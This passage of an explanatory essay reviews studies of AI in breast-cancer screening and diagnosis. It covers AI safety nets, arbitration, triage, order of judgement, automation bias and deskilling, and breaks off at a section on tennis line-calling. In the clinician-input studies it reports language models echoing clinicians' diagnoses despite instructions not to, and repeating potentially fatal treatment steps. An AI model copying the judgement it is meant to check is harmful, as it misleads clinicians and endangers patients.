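The radiologist had presumably already called the 1,726 scans that triggered the safety net without producing an alert suspicious. At least 9% of the alerts that did appear flagged a cancer. This is a good yield for screening, where about 5% of ordinary consensus cases turn out to be cancer. The true figure may be higher, because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and the consensus conference dismissed about half of the rest. The researchers planned two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the rejected alerts included cancers.

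The paper's claim that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other might have sent some of these scans to consensus without it. The comparison between groups is a better guide to the overall benefit. After weighting the data to make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no rise in recalls.

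More than half of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become invasive, and treating those does not benefit the woman. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was too small to rule out chance.

#### When the model labels first

The same product also has radiologists check the AI's decisions. Before anyone reads a scan, the second model may tag it as normal in the radiologist's worklist. In the AI group, the model tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or 12.9 per 100,000. In the control group, the model rated 107,164 scans as normal, but the radiologists' usual reading software did not display the tag. Radiologists found 25 cancers among those scans, or 23.3 per 100,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers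 instead of 20.

Automation bias would produce this pattern, since a radiologist who trusts the tag will look less carefully. But the counts are small. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.3 to almost 1, so the tag might have led radiologists to miss two-thirds of the detectable cancers or almost none.

Radiologists also chose, scan by scan, whether to use the software. Some read the whole batch of normal-tagged scans in Vara's program and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual one could enlarge all four images at once. A scan's group depended on which program the radiologists used to submit their reports. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged scan and changed programs for a closer look could therefore have moved a cancer into the control group. The study's main analysis corrects for this kind of sorting,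 but these raw counts are uncorrected.

The consensus and recall rates also fit poorly with careless checking. Radiologists sent 5.2% of tagged scans to consensus in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, and they recalled 1.2% and 1.1% respectively. If the tag had made them complacent, both rates should have been lower in the AI group. The difference in cancers found is therefore little more than a reason to run a randomised test.

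Recalls found cancer 38% of the time after a safety-net alert, but only 1% of the time (20 of 1,905) after a radiologist overrode a normal tag. This is mostly because the model put its normal tag on the scans least likely to show cancer, so any checker would have found few cancers among them. When the researchers simulated leaving every scan tagged normal unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, while recalls fell by 15% and the double-reading workload by 57%.

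### A check after the radiologists have finished

PRAIM's alert reaches a radiologist who is still deciding. In GEMINI, a study at the National Health Service (NHS) screening centre in Aberdeen, researchers withheld the AI's opinion until double reading and any arbitration had produced a final decision (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The radiologists knew the study was running, but they could not rely on the AI's answer for a particular woman.

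Among 10,889 women, the Mia software flagged 1,345 whom the radiologists had decided not to recall. Two or three reviewers looked again, recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine reading. Seven of the 11 were invasive. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so the flag led radiologists to reverse a decision they had reached after discussion.

Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and about 90% took no longer than an ordinary reading. The study reports review times in bands, and using the midpoint of each band gives a total of roughly 12 hours for all the timed reviews. With two or three people at each review, that is between 2 and 3.5 hours of staff time for each extra cancer found, not counting the tests on the 44 women who were recalled and did not have cancer. The extra check raised reading work by 6% and recalls by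 11.3%.

Reviewers dismissed 1,290 flags. In 54% of these cases they saw no notable change from the woman's earlier images, and in 30% the area the AI had marked looked benign. Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissals were mistakes, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not available.

An earlier version of this design began in Hungary in 2021. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe how four clinics introduced Mia in stages. In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 flags and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. In routine use, three radiologists shared the review of 1,186 flags, recalled 48 women and found 11 cancers. Across routine use and the extended pilot, which included the first pilot, the check found 24 more cancers with 70 more recalls and added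 4% to 6% to the reading workload.

The first pilot's perfect record does not rule out missed cancers. A reviewer who recalls only the most obvious cases will rarely be wrong about those cases, but may dismiss real cancers along with the false alarms. The clinics did not have the follow-up data to tell whether this happened.

A German study gave the AI a more formal role. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and a program called Transpara each read the scans of 15,356 women. Any scan with the program's top risk score of 10 went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had called it normal. The radiologists read the scans without the AI's results but had them at the conference.

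The third reader added 10 cancers to the 105 that double reading found, an increase of 9.5%. It also raised consensus cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. The conference therefore discussed 86 extra cases for each extra cancer. About one in 15 of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven recalls under double reading.

The AI and the radiologists tended to miss different cancers, which is necessary for one to be a useful check on the other. The AI caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often appear as a subtle distortion of the tissue, while the average radiologist caught about 7. But the AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found had features of a slower-growing type. Adding the AI as a third reader kept every cancer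 the radiologists had found. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI had replaced one of the radiologists, the programme would have found the same ten extra cancers but missed four or five others.

### Correct flags that reviewers overruled

These studies of added checks show how many cancers were found among the flags that reviewers accepted. Counting the cancers among the rejected flags takes years of follow-up. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old scans, so it had that follow-up.

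One study used mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres in London, with records covering the following 39 months. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. One arm used the original decisions of two radiologists or other trained readers. In the other, Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arms under each centre's usual rules. This design combines AI checking people with people checking AI, because the AI and the first reader judge the same scan separately and people make the final decision.

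Either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall afterwards. With two human readers, the figure fell from 15.4% to 5.9%. For women whose cancers were found at the next screening round, three years later, it fell from 34.0% to 8.1% in the AI arm. The AI had therefore picked up signs of many future cancers, but arbitration removed most of the advantage. The final detection rates, 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, were not significantly different.

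#### Why the readers said no

Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had recalled. Of these, 28 were interval cancers, 52 were found at the next screening round and 13 were cancers that the programme had originally detected. Specialists had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, and the arbitrators correctly found nothing alarming there. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with non-cancerous areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one.

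Earlier images were another reason for overruling the AI. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases, and readers often said that seeing them had changed their decision. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is reassuring. The readers also knew the AI did not use earlier images, so they had a sensible reason to trust their own comparison. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 12 considered the AI unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcium deposits.

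The arbitrators were also right far more often than they were wrong. They overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls that the AI had proposed for women without cancer. Only 584 of the 8,732 cases they reviewed involved cancer, including cancers diagnosed years later.

Even so, a rough comparison using the published figures is less flattering. The AI on its own flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and arbitrators upheld about 25 of those flags (24%). They also upheld 26% of the AI's false recalls. In the error formulas, a was therefore no higher than b for these cancers, which means that human review did almost nothing to separate the right flags from the wrong ones. For cancers that the original readers had found, however, the arbitrators rejected only 13 of more than 300 flags.

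This is a general difficulty with letting a person rule on a machine's flags. A flag is most useful when the person has overlooked something, but whatever made the problem hard to see also makes the flag hard to believe. The loss in London was probably smaller than the raw percentages suggest, because a recall based on the wrong part of the breast might not have led doctors to the cancer. When Warren and colleagues counted only flags in the right place, the AI's detection of interval cancers fell from 27% to 16%. They suggest that the software should show the type of abnormality and its confidence in each mark, and that it should use earlier images. They also suggest sending the cases about which the AI is most confident straight to recall, without arbitration.

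A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found signs of the same reluctance. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the consensus panel recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist. Together, these figures imply about ten cancers found per 1,000 AI flags and five per 1,000 radiologist flags.

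Two radiologists had already passed every scan that only the AI flagged, so those scans probably looked more normal, and the panel was not necessarily prejudiced against software. But such a high yield suggests that the panel required stronger evidence to act on an AI flag, and that requiring somewhat less would have found more cancers without too many unnecessary recalls. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar contrast. The panel recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists and 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI, but 2.5% of the women recalled from the first group had cancer, compared with 25% from the second.

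### Designs in which the AI sorts first

Arbitration matters less if AI is used mainly to decide how much human attention each scan receives. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI system, Transpara, scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also highlighted suspicious areas, which helps radiologists find cancers but also risks anchoring their judgment.

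Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. They did 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add two years of follow-up. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed in the AI group by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups.

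There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). ecancer's description of this as a 12% reduction is stronger than the result allows, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it succeeded. This is still valuable because it means that nearly half of the readings were removed without causing a large rise in missed cancers.

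Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found there afterwards. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so about 65 of the extra detections remain unexplained. Some were probably slow-growing cancers that standard screening would have found at the next round. Others might never have caused harm, and some of the gap may be due to chance. Results from the next round would help to distinguish these explanations, because if screening with AI had only found cancers earlier, the AI group should then have fewer left to find.

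In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. A study in Córdoba, Spain, tested what would happen if no radiologist read the lowest-risk scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that Transpara scored scans from 31,301 women, and the AI strategy automatically classed scores of 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading, so no woman's care depended on the AI alone, and the researchers could see what each strategy had missed.

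The AI strategy left 19,917 scans without a human reader and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, while standard reading found 198. The AI strategy alone found 54 cancers, and standard reading alone found 24. The software had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist working under the AI strategy would have seen them. The other 13 were on scans that two radiologists read with the AI's help.

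Nine of the 11 low-risk misses were on tomosynthesis scans, which combine several X-rays into a layered picture of the breast. Using the workload figures for each type of scan, that works out to about one missed cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans and about 0.2 per 1,000 unread ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to what radiologists found among the normal-tagged scans in PRAIM's control group. Leaving scans unread therefore looks considerably safer with ordinary mammograms, although two missed cancers are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

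Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%. The study allowed an increase of only 5% for the approach to count as no worse than double reading, although Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it met this standard. The researchers were cautious about adopting the approach, and Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* notes their call for additional quality checks if a large share of scans is not reviewed by a radiologist. The approach also raises the question of who is liable for a cancer on a scan that nobody read.

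### Cancers found and readings spent

The table compares each design's result with double reading in the same study. Programmes differ in which women they invite and how readily they recall them, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows. The recall figures for MASAI come from an interim analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| Design | Source | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Human reading | Women recalled |
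|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety net and normal tags, Germany | PRAIM | 5.7 to 6.7 | No comparison | 3.8% to 3.7% |
| AI check after the final decision, Aberdeen | de Vries and colleagues | 9.7 to 10.7 | 6% more | 4.5% to 5.0% |
| AI check after double reading, Hungary (routine use) | Ng and colleagues | 14.9 to 15.6 | 4% to 6% more across all phases | 7.7% to 8.0% |
| AI as third reader, Germany | Lehnen and colleagues | 6.8 to 7.5 | 61% more consensus cases | 4.5% to 5.5% |
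| AI as second reader, London | Warren and colleagues | 7.6 to 7.8 | About 40% less time | 4.2% to 3.9% |
| AI chooses one or two readers, Sweden | Gommers and colleagues | 5.0 to 6.4 | 44% less | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| AI leaves low-risk scans unread, Spain | OncoDaily | 6.3 to 7.3 | 64% less | 4.8% to 5.5% |

Outside London, every design found between 0.6 and 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Adding an AI check after the radiologists had read the scans did not clearly find more cancers than using AI to sort the scans beforehand. The large difference is in workload, which an added check increases and sorting reduces. The evidence for sorting is also better, because only the Swedish trial, which tested sorting, both assigned women at random and followed them for interval cancers. Several of the other results warrant some caution because Vara, Google and Kheiron, the company behind Mia, employed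 some of the researchers who studied their products.

AI can reduce the number of ordinary readings but increase the number of arbitrations. In London, the AI cut first and second readings by 46%, counting the scans it could not process. But arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues found that total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively. A centre short of senior staff could still be worse off, because radiographers at some centres do ordinary readings but not arbitrations.

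A programme can also use the reading time saved by sorting for a later check. De Vries and colleagues simulated a system in which the AI acts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first radiologist that a woman does not need to be recalled, and kept the extra review from the live study. The simulated system still found all 11 additional cancers, with slightly fewer recalls than double reading. It cut human readings by 31% if one person did each extra review and by 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that the first radiologist would read just as carefully without a human colleague reading the same scan, and only a live trial can test that.

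The amount of work the second check creates depends heavily on where a programme sets the threshold for a flag. In a simulation for the Hungarian clinics, a stricter threshold would have reduced the flags in routine use from 1,186 to 457 and missed only one of the 11 extra cancers. In Aberdeen, a stricter threshold would also have missed one cancer, and would have added 4% more work instead of 6%. Reviewers in both places spent most of their time on flags that rarely led to finding a cancer.

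However, a good threshold may become unsuitable over time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, using thresholds based on scans from around 2016. The AI flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 4% to 5%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rate to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. If the system had been live, arbitrators would have had to review the extra flags until then. A threshold that had become too strict would be harder to notice. The two services together found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so a fall in the number the AI caught each week could easily be mistaken for chance.

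## Experiments on who judges first, the person or the model

The breast-screening designs that put the AI first also differed from the others in their thresholds and numbers of readers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of order. Several research teams have tested order more directly by giving people written cases or photographs and randomizing whether the person or the model answers first.

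### Seventy physicians and six written cases

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer on a 19-point scheme without knowing whether it came from a physician or the model.

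The researchers used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with clinicians. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The model replied with its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, and the physicians kept or revised their answers.

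Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% after a second opinion from the model and 85% when the model went first. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two orders was not. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of the model going second to 7.6 points in favour of it going first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

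The group that saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most affect a patient's care. This is some evidence for putting the model first, but the interval is wide and this was one of several comparisons. A second opinion improved these answers in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The paper gives the model's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The discussion mentions a median of 89.5%, so the abstract probably reports a median and the results an average. Both figures are based on only 30 answers, five for each case. The model's score did not differ significantly from the scores of the physicians who used it.

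### When the model knows the doctor's answer

Asking the physicians first kept their initial judgement independent of the model, but it gave the model their answers. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, half from each group, to see whether this affected the model's own list of diagnoses. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in that list in 48% of cases when the model had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. This happened despite instructions to the model to disregard the physician's answers. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and the sample is small, but the gap is very large.

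An auditor that repeats the doctor's answer is less useful because its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right. Suppose a doctor's main diagnosis is right 75% of the time. A model that has not seen the diagnosis includes it in its own list in 95% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. If the model agrees, the chance that the doctor is right rises from 75% to 90%, and the model's disagreement catches 70% of the errors. Now suppose the model reads the diagnosis first, and includes it in 99% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. Agreement then raises the chance only to 79%, and disagreement catches only 20% of the errors. In the error formula, s has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2, although the model agrees with the doctor more often.

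Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models, some at several settings for how long the model reasons, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant answered alone and then again after reading a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. In one version, the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, and reading it made the models less likely to include that diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average.

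The losses varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, but between 1.7 and 4.4 when it reasoned at length. The researchers also included bad next steps in the clinician's reasoning. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its highest reasoning setting. A buyer can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model. The choice matters for AI Consult, which sends GPT-4o the clinician's diagnosis along with the notes and sometimes endorsed wrong treatments that clinicians had already written down.

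A good clinician's reasoning helped every model. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often. This gain is much less useful for auditing than its size suggests, because a model that copies a correct diagnosis gives the clinician no new information.

#### How blind review works for a model

Blind review prevents this copying. The software sends the model the facts of the case without the clinician's diagnosis or plan, saves the answer and flags any important disagreement. The model can still critique the clinician's plan afterward, because its first answer is already on record.

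Even in blind review, the model is not fully independent, because medical notes contain traces of the clinician's thinking, such as the questions they asked and the tests they ordered. A model can infer from a request for a lung scan that someone suspected a clot. Where the diagnosis must stay in the notes, Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was uncertain recovered lost accuracy in the three models they tried. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in most runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

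Everett's trial had no group in which the physician and the model both worked without seeing the other's analysis. Physicians who answered second had seen the model's analysis, and the model had usually seen the physician's when it answered second. The 8.9% advantage for putting the model first might therefore come from the model giving better advice when it hadn't seen the physician's analysis. If so, physicians could answer first without losing that advantage, provided the model still didn't see their answers. GEMINI came closer to this design, because the radiologists decided before seeing the AI's opinion and the software read the scans rather than the radiologists' conclusions.

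### When the person has seen the model's answer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomised whether the person or the AI judged first in two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 marks was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right on ten of the 12 shown to lay people and about 79% of those shown to physicians.

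Participants in the human-first groups answered alone, then answered again with the AI's suggestion. Those in the AI-first groups answered with the suggestion first, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Because everyone judged each image twice, extra thinking time could not explain a difference between the two orders.

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Physicians had a much harder task, and the advice raised the share whose first choice was right from 11.5% to about 33%. Whether the person or the AI judged first made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment. For lay people, the interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect of more than about three percentage points, but for physicians it runs from a nine-point advantage for AI-first to a five-point advantage for human-first.

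According to the paper's abstract, AI-first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The main text supports this only indirectly, because its analysis of order reports how many participants were "deferential" rather than how accurate participants were on the images the AI got wrong. Deferential participants answered incorrectly on all of those images. Their share was 8.4 percentage points higher under AI-first among lay people, and 19 percentage points higher among physicians who read explanations written by a language model. Neither difference was statistically significant.

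This is also a poor measure of deference, because each person saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right would count as deferential about three-quarters of the time. The experiments therefore leave considerable uncertainty about how the order of judging affects people's responses to wrong advice.

The results show more clearly that wrong advice hurts lay people. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points if the AI gave only its answer and a confidence level, and by 21.1 points if a language model explained the answer. Physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students did defer to the AI more often on the same images. But the physicians' accuracy also started at only 11.5%, so it had little room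 to fall.

#### Pathologists under time pressure

Experts who start with more right answers do lose some of them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum one DNA sequencing method requires.

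On average, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. But in 38 of the 560 judgements (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of the 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 the expert moved from the wrong side to the right one. Both results are possible because the experts roughly averaged their own earlier estimate (with a weight of 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). For example, if an expert's first estimate is 14%, the AI's is 42% and the truth is 24%, the expert's final estimate will be about 26%, which is much closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the threshold.

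Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They overturned 19 right answers both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Averaging two independent estimates is sensible if both are about equally good, so a weight near a half is not a bias in itself. The problem is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less. Some of the 38 reversals may also not have been caused by the AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice and no group repeated the task without the AI.

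### What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong

Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

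The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because the second group missed out on useful help, rather than because the AI led them into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Separating the two effects requires recording each physician's own answer before they see the AI's.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports results from 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. When the model disagreed with them, their response depended heavily on whether it cited a source that seemed to support its answer. Without such a source, physicians who were wrong adopted the model's right answer 34% of the time, and physicians who were right adopted its wrong answer 8% of the time. With such a source, the figures were 77% and 65%.

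These rates are a and b in the error formula, so they determine how good the model must be for its advice to help. Among disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right, the advice improves accuracy if the model is right more than 19% of the time at the first pair of rates, and more than 46% at the second. A convincing citation therefore makes a good model more useful, but it also makes a bad one far more harmful. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

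### Skill after working with a model

A person who decides first keeps practising the whole task, which could matter more over a career than a few points of accuracy today. Studies of skill have mostly looked at exposure to AI rather than at who judges first, so they test this argument only indirectly.

In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible polyps on the live video while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

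Loss of skill is one explanation. But the study was not randomised, and the season or mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Once a centre has the software, the patients doctors still examine without it may also differ from the rest.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were almost the same at the end as at the beginning (odds ratio 1.03,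 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after the period with the software.

The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 lies below the Norwegian intervals for both groups, so a loss that large looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. But the experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

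#### Learning from the model

Beginners can also learn from AI. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices were right 68% of the time without AI, 71% if they had it only in training, 75% if they had it only while diagnosing and 81% if they had it in both phases. Having AI in just one phase raised accuracy by reducing false alarms, but those novices missed more cancers than the group without AI. The group with AI in both phases missed fewer.

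The second experiment tested whether any of the benefit lasted. One group had AI for the first 15 of 30 cases and then worked alone. Its accuracy on the last 15 cases was ten points higher than that of novices who had never had AI. This is good evidence of learning, but the experiment was short and the participants had little skill to lose, so it cannot show how ten years of using AI would affect a specialist.

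He and colleagues also measured whether novices made the same mistakes as each other. The researchers' index of shared errors fell from 47 without AI to 26 when novices used the same AI tool while diagnosing. Part of that fall is automatic, because people who make fewer errors have fewer to share.

The researchers also simulated panels in which two novices gave opinions and a third broke any tie. If novices who are right 68% of the time made errors independently, such a panel would be right about 76% of the time. Panels without AI were 6 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. This gap was only 2 points for novices who used AI while diagnosing, but 7 points for those who used it only in training, so training with AI made novices individually more accurate but their errors slightly more alike. An organisation that relies on second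 opinions should therefore measure how much its staff's errors overlap, as well as how often each person is right.

### What order changes

Who judges first seems to affect which mistakes go uncorrected more than it affects average accuracy, partly because correcting mistakes takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When reviewers had to supply the right figure for any error they reported, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

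When the model goes first, the person can accept its answer with no further work, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the model's. More of the person's own mistakes remain when the person goes first, because ignoring a flag is easier than acting on it. The red alerts that Penda's clinicians left unresolved fit this pattern. Designers can change the balance by making corrections easier to accept, for example with one click, but this will also make false alarms easier to accept.

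#### Does keeping the person first cost accuracy?

If a model alone scores 87% and physicians who use it as a second opinion score 82%, asking the physicians first seems to waste some of the model's ability. The trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises also suggest this. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did very well. In another, GPT-4 helped physicians make better decisions about managing patients, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

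The earlier formula for two judges who work separately shows when this objection holds. If the person's error rate is h, the model's is m, and both are wrong in a share c of cases, the model is right in (h − c)/(h + m − 2c) of their disagreements. Whoever settles those disagreements must be right more often than that, or the organisation would do better to side with the model every time.

Suppose the person errs on 10% of cases and the model's errors are independent of the person's. If the model errs on 8%, it is right in 56% of disagreements. At the rates in the false-reliance study, physicians would settle about 59% of those disagreements correctly, with or without a supporting citation, so the final decisions would be slightly better than the model's own. If the model errs on 2%, it is right in 84% of disagreements. Physicians would then settle 43% correctly without a citation and 70%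 with one, so the final decisions would be worse than the model's own. The objection is therefore correct when the model is much better than the person, and models have improved a great deal since Everett's team recruited its physicians in the winter of 2024–25.

But the loss comes from giving the person the final say, and would arise in either order. An organisation can ask the physician first and still use the model's answer in the kinds of disagreement where the model has clearly been right more often, or send those cases to a second physician. Asking the physician first then takes extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy. It also gives the organisation a continuing record of how often its physicians are right unaided, which it needs to judge whether the model is better.

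The scores for models alone also come from written cases, in which someone has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most irrelevant details. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the model. In a clinic, a physician who gathers this information will usually form an opinion along the way, so asking for that opinion before showing the model's answer adds little work.

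## Tennis umpires: how people decide when a machine can overrule them

In most of the clinical studies, a physician could reject the model's advice. Tennis officials had to accept Hawk-Eye's rulings from March 2006, when a professional tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida, first let players use the system to challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct the ball's path and estimate where it bounced.

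Line calls are a good way to study how people decide when a machine can overrule them, because every ball lands either in or out and Hawk-Eye locates the bounce with an average error of 3.6 mm. By contrast, the physicians who rated Penda's visits often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The cameras also capture all the information an umpire has about the bounce, whereas a doctor may know something that never reached the notes. Hawk-Eye was already tracking balls for television before players could use it to challenge calls, so researchers can compare umpires' calls before and after challenges began.

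### What changed when players could appeal

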